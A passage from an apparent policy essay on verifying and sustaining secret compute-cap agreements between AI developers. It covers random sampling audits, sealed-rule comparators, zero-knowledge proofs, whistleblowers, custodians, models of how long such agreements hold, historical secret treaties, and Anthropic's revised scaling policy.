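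B could respond by hiding the whole violation in one record, which a check of 30 records would find only 20% of the time. The monitor can counter this by sampling chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) instead of records. If the false record covers 10% of the year's chip-hours, 30 random draws have about a 96% chance of hitting it.

The same principle works on a much larger scale. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. The calculation assumes that the monitor recognises every false record it checks. It also covers only declared work, so it doesn't apply to a site that B has kept off the list.

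If the monitor finds a breach, it can tell A which clause B broke and show A the evidence. Its contract determines what it can tell the public, and embedded evaluators have likewise had to negotiate publication rights. Readers of a one-line certificate have to trust the monitor, because they cannot see the rule it applied.

### When the monitor does not know the rule

The parties may not want the people who inspect their data centres to read the annex. They can divide the work between a monitor, who gathers facts, and a comparator, a separate person or machine that holds the rule. The comparator receives the facts and reports whether the rule was kept or broken.

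Cankaya and colleagues have designed a system that separates these tasks, although they did not have secret rules in mind:

1. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world hash everything that passes through.
2. The monitor receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
3. The monitor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
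4. The facility re-runs the work and checks whether it followed the rules. If the operator alters the data, it will no longer match the hash.

The system also uses passive optical splitters, so the operator can see exactly what the monitor receives. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. That estimate excludes the secure facility and physical security for the data centre. The device would also make it hard to take the results of undeclared work out of a data centre, but would not directly stop the work itself.

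A and B could place their annex in the secure facility, which would then act as the comparator. Baker and colleagues think much of the testing equipment could be the same for any rule, because most of the task is establishing which models, data and code the operator used. If the facility can output only "pass" or "fail", the operator has less reason to fear a leak of trade secrets.

A monitor who does not know the rule may collect the wrong facts. If the annex counts fine-tuning toward the limit and the monitor records only original training runs, the comparator could clear a developer that has broken the limit. A and B can avoid this by giving the monitor every definition and withholding only the numerical limit. This does not work for a secret ban on a research method, because defining the method would reveal the ban. To keep the ban hidden, B would have to let the monitor collect all its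 code and experiment records, which exposes more of B's work than if the monitor knew the rule.

The comparator should also be able to return "uncertain". If the monitor measures a run at 1.9 × 10^27 operations, give or take 10%, the true figure could lie on either side of the cap. Even small error rates matter when breaches are rare. If a comparator catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers, and one check in ten involves a real breach, then a third of its "broken" results will be false. An accused developer therefore needs a way to appeal to someone who can see both the annex and the measurements.

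### Proving that a figure is under a sealed limit

A secure chip could compare B's compute with the hidden cap. A and B would first inspect the chip's program and then load the cap. The monitor would load a signed figure for B's compute. The chip would check that the cap matched the published commitment, compare the two numbers and sign a one-word answer.

Some recent AI chips already have such a feature, called confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it can let two parties run an agreed program on private data and learn only the result, though it is unlikely to withstand attacks by every state. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Comparing two numbers takes so little computing that A and B could use a much simpler device, which would be easier for both to inspect.

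More ambitious hardware would also measure the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed processor that would sit beside the AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure and count their operations without counting any twice. The processor could also support a claim that the chips had not done certain kinds of work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

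A zero-knowledge proof can make the comparison without a trusted chip. It convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Let L be the cap and x the compute that B used, both in units of 10^24 operations. The proof would work roughly as follows:

1. A and B publish a commitment to L, using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. The monitor measures x and signs a commitment to it.
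2. Anyone can combine the two commitments to get a commitment to L − x, without learning either number.
3. B writes L − x as a sum of powers of two and commits to each binary digit.
4. B proves that every digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they give L − x. It does this by answering random challenges that it could not reliably answer if the claim were false.

With a cap of 2,000 units and a run of 1,400, the difference is 600, which is a sum of powers of two (512 + 64 + 16 + 8). If B had used 3,000 units, the proof would fail, because the difference would be −1,000 and a sum of powers of two can't be negative. A reader who checks a valid proof learns that x is no greater than L, but not the value of either.

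This comparison takes little computation. Bulletproofs, a method published in 2018, produces such proofs in less than a kilobyte, and a laptop can make one in under a second. Proving that x itself is correct takes far more computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. Training a frontier model involves an enormous number of such steps, so proving an entire run this way is still impractical.

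For now, a monitor would have to measure x by other means and use the zero-knowledge proof only for the comparison. The result would be no more reliable than the measurement. If B had trained another model at an undeclared site, the proof would still be valid.

### What repeated answers reveal

Each answer from a comparator reveals a little about the hidden rule. Suppose the rule caps a run at a whole number of units from 1 to 1,000, and the monitor can submit any figure. The monitor first asks whether a run of 500 units would be allowed, and the answer rules out about half the possibilities. It then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, so ten questions are enough to find the cap.

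Real measurements reveal less about the cap. If B trains models of 300, 450 and 620 units, and the comparator returns "kept" each time, the monitor learns only that the cap is at least 620. If the comparator later returns "broken" for a run of 700, the monitor would learn that the cap is between 620 and 699.

A and B can limit the leak by having the comparator reject any figure unless both B and the monitor have signed it. They can also ask for one answer a year that covers every run, but A might then learn of a breach eleven months late.

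The answers may also reveal information about B unrelated to the cap. Daley warns that a series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use to work out when the next model was due. The rival could also keep the reports and study them later with better AI.

### What outsiders can contribute

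People who have not read the rule can still discover facts, but they may not know whether those facts show a breach. Suppose a satellite company finds an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s. On the earlier assumption about their speed, the site could reach 10^24 operations in three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need 16 years to reach 2 × 10^27. All of these are realistic limits, since Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals whose strict caps on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The discovery could therefore be strong evidence of a breach or almost none, depending on the undisclosed limit.

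The parties could make such evidence more useful by adding a public rule to the hidden one. If A and B publicly promise to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, anyone who finds an undeclared one has found a breach, whatever the annex contains.

A journalist who reported that B had trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations could help A without knowing about the cap. A could confront B with the article and keep its own sources secret. Journalists sometimes obtain the hidden terms too, as the Associated Press did with the arrangement for inspecting Parchin, but the parties cannot rely on a leak when they design an agreement.

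Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable outside source because they may know things that no sensor can measure. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" listed by the developer for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. Many of them might know roughly how large a training run was, but they wouldn't know that it had broken a secret cap.

One remedy is to let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the monitor regularly in person, as Baker and colleagues suggest. For example, B's engineers could read a statement that the company's largest run of the year used 1.4 × 10^27 operations. An engineer who knew that the real figure was 3 × 10^27 could report the lie without learning the cap. This would work less well for a secret research ban, because employees reading a list of declared projects might not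 notice what was missing or know why it mattered.

Scher would also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret agreement may produce no public fine that could pay for a reward, so A and B would have to set up a fund in advance. For whistleblowers in hostile states, Scher suggests asylum that covers their families.

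He also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. This is cheap, but he concedes that it would not stop a highly capable cheat. Methods that rely on staff may also become less effective as AI takes over more research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

### How a party can exploit ambiguity

Even good evidence leaves some doubt, and the parties may disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks in early 1963. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientific result required either number. Each government had made a political choice about how much risk to accept. The treaty they signed that year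 did not ban underground tests.

Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Daley expects opponents of AI agreements to argue similarly, presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification cannot work.

When a rule is hidden, a dishonest party can more easily dispute what it means or whether it was broken, because outsiders cannot check the party's claims against the text. If A accuses B of exceeding the cap, B can dispute what the annex counts as a training run or claim that A agreed to an exception. If A wants to leave the agreement, it can invent a breach and refuse to give details on the grounds that the terms are secret.

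Scher proposes that developers register a plan for each research project with the monitoring body before starting it, which would remove some of these excuses. If banned work then took place, either the body had approved it by mistake or the developer had evaded registration, which would itself be a clear violation. B could similarly submit the planned size of each training run to the comparator and learn beforehand whether the annex allowed it. This would give A earlier warning, but each answer would reveal more about the cap to anyone who saw both the plan and the reply.

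The parties can also agree in advance how to respond to unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. At each stage, the accuser will probably want more access, and the accused may fear that the accuser really wants to spy. If the accused refuses, the doubt remains and the accuser has a reason to demand more. Daley thinks joint technical tests before an agreement could slow this cycle by showing what each method can detect and what information it leaks. The parties would still have to choose someone they both trusted to judge the evidence, and that person would need to read the annex.

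## Whether custody makes commitments last

Even a judge whom both developers trust can rule only on their past actions. Whether A and B continue to observe their compute cap depends on what each would lose by breaking it and how fast the gain from breaking it grows. A custodian might prolong the agreement by preserving its text for future leaders, settling disputes over the wording, or letting a wronged party prove a breach to outsiders.

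### Preserving and interpreting the text

Governments sometimes lose track of secret promises. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that their countries would continue full collaboration on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the memorandum. The British sent them a photocopy in July 1945. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently misfiled it there because the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", sounded like naval equipment.

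In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off most of the collaboration. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no act if Congress had seen an earlier agreement the two leaders signed at Quebec in 1943. A custodian instructed to show the texts to new leaders could have removed this ignorance. But that might not have saved the collaboration, because some of President Truman's senior officials knew of the promises and Truman signed the act anyway.

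Romania's secret alliance with Austria-Hungary and Germany failed even though the text survived. King Carol I's government concluded it in 1883 for protection against Russia and renewed it several times, but only the king and a few senior politicians knew of it. In August 1914 Carol revealed it to a council of political leaders and urged them to join the war on his allies' side. Almost all refused, arguing that Austria-Hungary had started the war, so a defensive treaty did not apply, and that parliament had never ratified it. Romania stayed neutral until 1916, when it joined the other side.

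People who first hear of a promise on the day it falls due may not feel bound by it. A and B could reduce this risk by requiring every new chief executive to read the annex and sign it within a month of taking office. If the custodian, C, did not receive the signature by then, it would warn the other company.

C could also stop a disagreement over wording from ending an agreement that both companies still want. If A thinks fine-tuning counts toward the cap and B does not, A may conclude in May that B has breached the cap and start exceeding it too in June. C could settle the question within days if the annex named C as interpreter and the companies had deposited their negotiating notes with the text. The notes would help less with a training method invented after the companies wrote them. An interpreter would probably not have saved the Romanian alliance, since the politicians wanted to stay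 out of the war for other reasons.

### When the gain from cheating grows

Proving a breach to outsiders is different because it increases the loss a party expects from cheating. The compliance condition used so far compares that expected loss with a fixed gain of 10. A fixed gain is unrealistic for a limit on AI training. If rivals and customers come to depend more on AI each year, a secretly trained model will probably be worth more each year.

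Suppose instead that the gain starts at 4 and doubles every year. If L is the expected loss from a breach, the agreement holds for T years, where:

4 × 2^T = L, so T = log₂(L/4)

With the earlier illustrative figures, if the partner can prove nothing to outsiders, L is 6 and the agreement lasts about 0.6 years, or seven months. If the partner can prove a breach four times in five, L is 14 and the agreement lasts about 1.8 years. Being able to prove most breaches therefore triples how long the agreement lasts, but adds less than 15 months.

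A custodian provides this benefit only to the extent that the parties expect it to release the text. In the table, the partner is assumed to have a 0.64 chance of proving its case with the annex from C, and no chance without it.

| Chance that C releases the annex | Expected loss from a breach | How long the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0.6 years |
| 25% | 7.6 | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 9.2 | 1.2 years |
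| 75% | 10.8 | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 12.4 | 1.6 years |

If B is sure that C will never open the envelope, the deposit does not deter B from cheating, however safely C stores it. Deterrence depends on B's opinion of C on the day B is tempted, which may be years after the signing. By then C may have lost its funding, or B may have become C's largest client. C could keep its threat believable by publishing a yearly notice that it still holds the annex and has the staff and money to release it.

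Faster progress shortens the agreement with or without a custodian. If the gain doubles every six months instead of every year, the agreement lasts about three and a half months without proof and eleven months with it. Raising the penalty does little to offset this, because doubling the expected loss extends the agreement by only one doubling period. For the agreement to last ten years with a gain that doubles annually, the expected loss would have to be 4,096, almost 300 times the 14 in the example.

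The parties would do better to make the penalty grow or the gain from cheating shrink. If the expected loss rose by half each year, perhaps because A and B kept adding to a cash deposit, the agreement would last 1.4 years without proof and 4.4 years with it. They could also raise the cap in steps, as Finke proposes, so that neither would ever gain much by cheating, although a cap that rose as fast as the developers wanted to train would not restrain them. A custodian would be useful for keeping a dated record of each increase.

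These durations may be overestimates, because they assume A's power to retaliate stays the same. Much of that power is the threat to abandon the cap. If both companies expect the agreement to collapse in month 22, abandoning it in month 21 would end only a few weeks of restraint. Each company then has a reason to cheat sooner, which makes the expected collapse earlier still.

In the worst case, A's power to retaliate falls to zero. If A can still prove a breach four times in five, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8, and the agreement lasts one year. If A can prove nothing, the expected loss is zero and B cheats on the first day. This is the best argument in the example for custody over private credibility. The danger is smaller in practice, because companies and governments rarely know when an agreement will end, and they have means of retaliation, such as trade restrictions, that don't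 expire with it.

If the gain from breaching an agreement doubles at a steady rate, a fixed penalty deters breach for a fixed number of doublings, whatever the rate. In practice, the gain might level off, or jump when one company makes a discovery.

### Leaks and feared releases

Some promises hold partly because each side could embarrass the other by revealing them, as Yarhi-Milo argues. A leak removes that threat. Suppose B would be hurt if outsiders learned that the cap exists, and the risk of A telling them raises B's expected loss from 6 to 10. The agreement would then last about 1.3 years. If a newspaper prints the annex after nine months, B has already suffered the embarrassment and A has nothing left to reveal. B's expected loss drops back to 6, while the gain from cheating has reached 6.7, so B has a reason to cheat.

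A leak has the opposite effect if outsiders approve of the cap and would punish a breach. Once they know its terms, the expected loss rises to 12.4 and the agreement stays in force for 1.6 years. The same article could therefore end one agreement and strengthen another, depending on whether the public objects more to the promise or to breaking it.

If each holder has a 95% chance of keeping quiet each year, as assumed earlier, the secret has about a 60% chance of lasting five years without a custodian and 46% with one. This extra risk does little harm to a short agreement. Even if every leak ended the deal at once, an agreement with a fully reliable custodian would last 1.4 years on average instead of 1.6, well above the 0.6 years without one. The risk of a leak matters more for an agreement meant to last decades.

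Fear of an authorised release can do similar damage. Suppose C must publish the annex on 1 January 2030 and B expects the text to embarrass it. B may demand the annex back in 2029, or leave the agreement before the publication date. If A foresees this, it may cheat first. If release instead depends on a finding of breach, B could leave when the investigation begins and claim that C no longer has authority over it. The custody contract can deal with this by requiring C to finish the inquiry and publish its ruling on anything B did before it left.

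### The secret protocol of 1939

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a public ten-year treaty of non-aggression and a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The protocol put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere and Lithuania in the German one, and split Poland. In September a second secret protocol moved most of Lithuania to the Soviet sphere and gave Germany more of Poland in exchange. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941.

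The secret began to leak within a day. Hans von Herwarth, a diplomat at the German embassy in Moscow, described the protocol to an American colleague, Charles Bohlen, on 24 August. The US government did not publish what it had learned, and the two signatories went ahead with the partition.

In 1945 a German official led the Allies to microfilm of foreign ministry files that included the protocol. An American newspaper printed the text in 1946, and the US State Department published it in 1948. Moscow still denied that the protocol existed until December 1989, when the Soviet Congress of People's Deputies acknowledged and condemned it after a commission had examined the copies and compared them with later events. The Soviet originals emerged from a Moscow archive in 1992.

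The copies showed that the protocol existed and what it said, but the Soviet government could dismiss them as forgeries because it controlled the other original. A neutral custodian with a signed text could have settled the dispute decades earlier. That would have mattered to Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians, who relied on the protocol in their independence campaigns of the late 1980s to show that the Soviet Union had taken their countries illegally.

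The copies played no part in keeping the pact in force for 22 months or in ending it. Germany wanted to avoid a war with the Soviet Union while it fought Poland and then France, and the Soviet Union wanted territory and time. Each could see roughly where the other's armies had stopped. Hitler broke the pact once he believed he could win, and he did so by sending millions of soldiers across the border, which Stalin could recognize as a breach without a document.

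Germany broke both the public non-aggression treaty and its secret protocol when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The treaty had been public since 1939, but it lasted no longer than the hidden agreement to divide Europe. Neither government cared much whether outsiders thought it was honest, so the prospect of their disapproval did little to protect either text, and a custodian could not have changed that.

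### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A promise can also end without anyone breaking it. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safeguards for their level. The company told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this promise was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

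Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

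In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old structure no longer worked:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
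- The political climate had moved against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, and they had moved slowly.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

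The company says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These are the company's own reasons for releasing itself from a burdensome promise, and it also had a commercial interest in continuing to train models. Still, they fit the example of a growing gain. Anthropic would have lost less by pausing in 2023 than in 2026, when it had more revenue to lose and its rivals had more capable models.

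Part of the pledge remains, with conditions. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

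Publishing the policy did not stop Anthropic from changing its original pledge, but it let anyone see the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the new policy with the old one and called the revision the most significant so far. The policy's change log also shows smaller retreats. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it widened the group of insiders that its current security standard did not have to protect against. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, while keeping an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

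A custodian who only held the policy and recorded each amendment would have added little, since Anthropic already published both. The pledge was vulnerable because the company that made it could also change it. Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to help oversee it. An outside partner with a veto could have made the change harder, but a right to veto amendments is a much larger power than custody. Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's agreement to change their hidden terms, yet they amended the contract repeatedly.

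If Anthropic had made the same promise in a sealed letter, it could have withdrawn the letter without telling anyone. A custodian could at least have announced that the hidden pledge had ended.

An outside body might also help with Anthropic's argument about competitors. A company that would pause only if its rivals were equally careful needs reliable evidence about them, which they may not want to publish. A monitor trusted by all of them could confirm that each had met the condition. Anthropic's new policy partly does this for Anthropic itself. External reviewers would receive its reports on catastrophic risk with few or no redactions and publish their assessment within about a month. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Competitors could learn something about Anthropic from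 these reviews, but Anthropic would not learn about its competitors from them.

### What research on secret alliances can show

Most of the quantitative research on secret agreements between states concerns military alliances. If secrecy made commitments fragile, secret alliances should have ended sooner than public ones, or their members should have broken them more often. The published evidence does not settle whether either happened, largely because most secret alliances come from one period.

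*Secrecy among Friends* (Kuo 2020) found that more than 80% of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely secret, and that secret alliances were rare in other periods. Kuo's book *Following the Leader* says that nearly all alliances were secret before the First World War and that a negligible share have been since. Comparing secret with public alliances is therefore close to comparing Bismarck's Europe with the Cold War, and those periods differed in much besides secrecy.

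Researchers also disagree about how often states honour alliances of any kind. In 2000, Leeds and colleagues estimated that states honoured around 75% of commitments tested by war. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) lowered the figure to 50% for 1816 to 2003. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that war invoked over two centuries. Its rate for the years after 1945 is lower, in large part because of a few closely related cases in multi-member alliances. The estimates vary partly because researchers define a fulfilled commitment differently. With differences this large, an effect of secrecy would be hard to detect unless it were also large.

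None of these headline figures separates secret alliances from public ones. States kept more of their promises in the era that included most of the secret alliances, but this does not show that secrecy helps, because the wars and governments of the two eras also differed.

Another difficulty is that these studies observe only alliances tested by war. FFI's *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report from Norway's defence research institute, points out that an alliance that deters an attack never enters the sample. This particularly affects the comparison with secret alliances, because only an alliance that attackers know about can deter them. The public alliances in the sample are the ones that failed to deter an attack, so they may be weaker than average. Secret alliances were less likely to be excluded in this way.

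In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub found that secret alliances made conflict more likely, apparently because a rival underestimates a state whose allies it does not know about. The finding does not show whether the allies kept their word, but it does suggest that states call on secret allies in conflicts that public alliances might have prevented.

States also choose secrecy for reasons that may affect how long an alliance lasts. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) uses a formal model in which an alliance combines its members' strength but also reveals whose side they are on. When other states are very unsure whose side that is, the members may prefer to hide the alliance to avoid revealing themselves as adversaries. Such an alliance might end early even if its members had published it, because their interests were changing.

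Millard's *Secret Alliances* combines quantitative data with case studies of the 1939 pact, the British, French and Israeli plan to attack Egypt in 1956, and an agreement between South Africa and Swaziland. He suggests that two states form a secret alliance when their bargaining with a third has broken down, often to divide something between themselves. The reasons he gives for states breaking their obligations include new leaders, a changed security environment and conflicting military commitments. His chapter on violations is titled "Never meant to last". If states use secret alliances mainly for a single operation, a short life may mean that the alliance achieved its purpose.

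Kuo's explanation for the secrecy of the years before 1916 suggests one way a hidden commitment could lose value. An ally that has only a secret promise will notice if its partner makes a public promise to somebody else, and may conclude that it now ranks second. Similarly, if developer B signed a public safety agreement with another company while insisting that its cap with developer A stay sealed, A might doubt how seriously B took the cap.

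*Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* predicts that secret alliances will not last as long as public ones, because their members can do less in peacetime to reassure each other. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures on duration, and it acknowledges that historians may be undercounting modern secret alliances because they are secret.

Even whether an alliance counts as secret is uncertain. Germany and Austria-Hungary made their alliance in secret in 1879, published it in 1888, and kept it until 1918. Researchers will count 39 years of durable secrecy if they classify the alliance by how it began, but nine years of secrecy and thirty of publicity if they classify it year by year. Kuo's category of partly covert ties raises the same question for any treaty with a secret annex.

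No study appears to have compared agreements whose terms a custodian held with similar agreements that had no custodian. Such a study would be hard to do even if the records were open. Parties that distrust each other have the most reason to pay for a custodian, which would make custody look harmful, but parties that intend to comply have the least to fear from one, which would make it look helpful. A fair test would need agreements with and without a custodian that covered similar subjects, had similar stakes and were signed at about the same time.

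Individual cases do not show whether custody makes commitments last. The IAEA's confidential arrangements with Iran in 2015 ended on schedule after about five months, too soon to test durability. Kennedy kept his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles even though it had no custodian, but he needed less than six months to carry it out.
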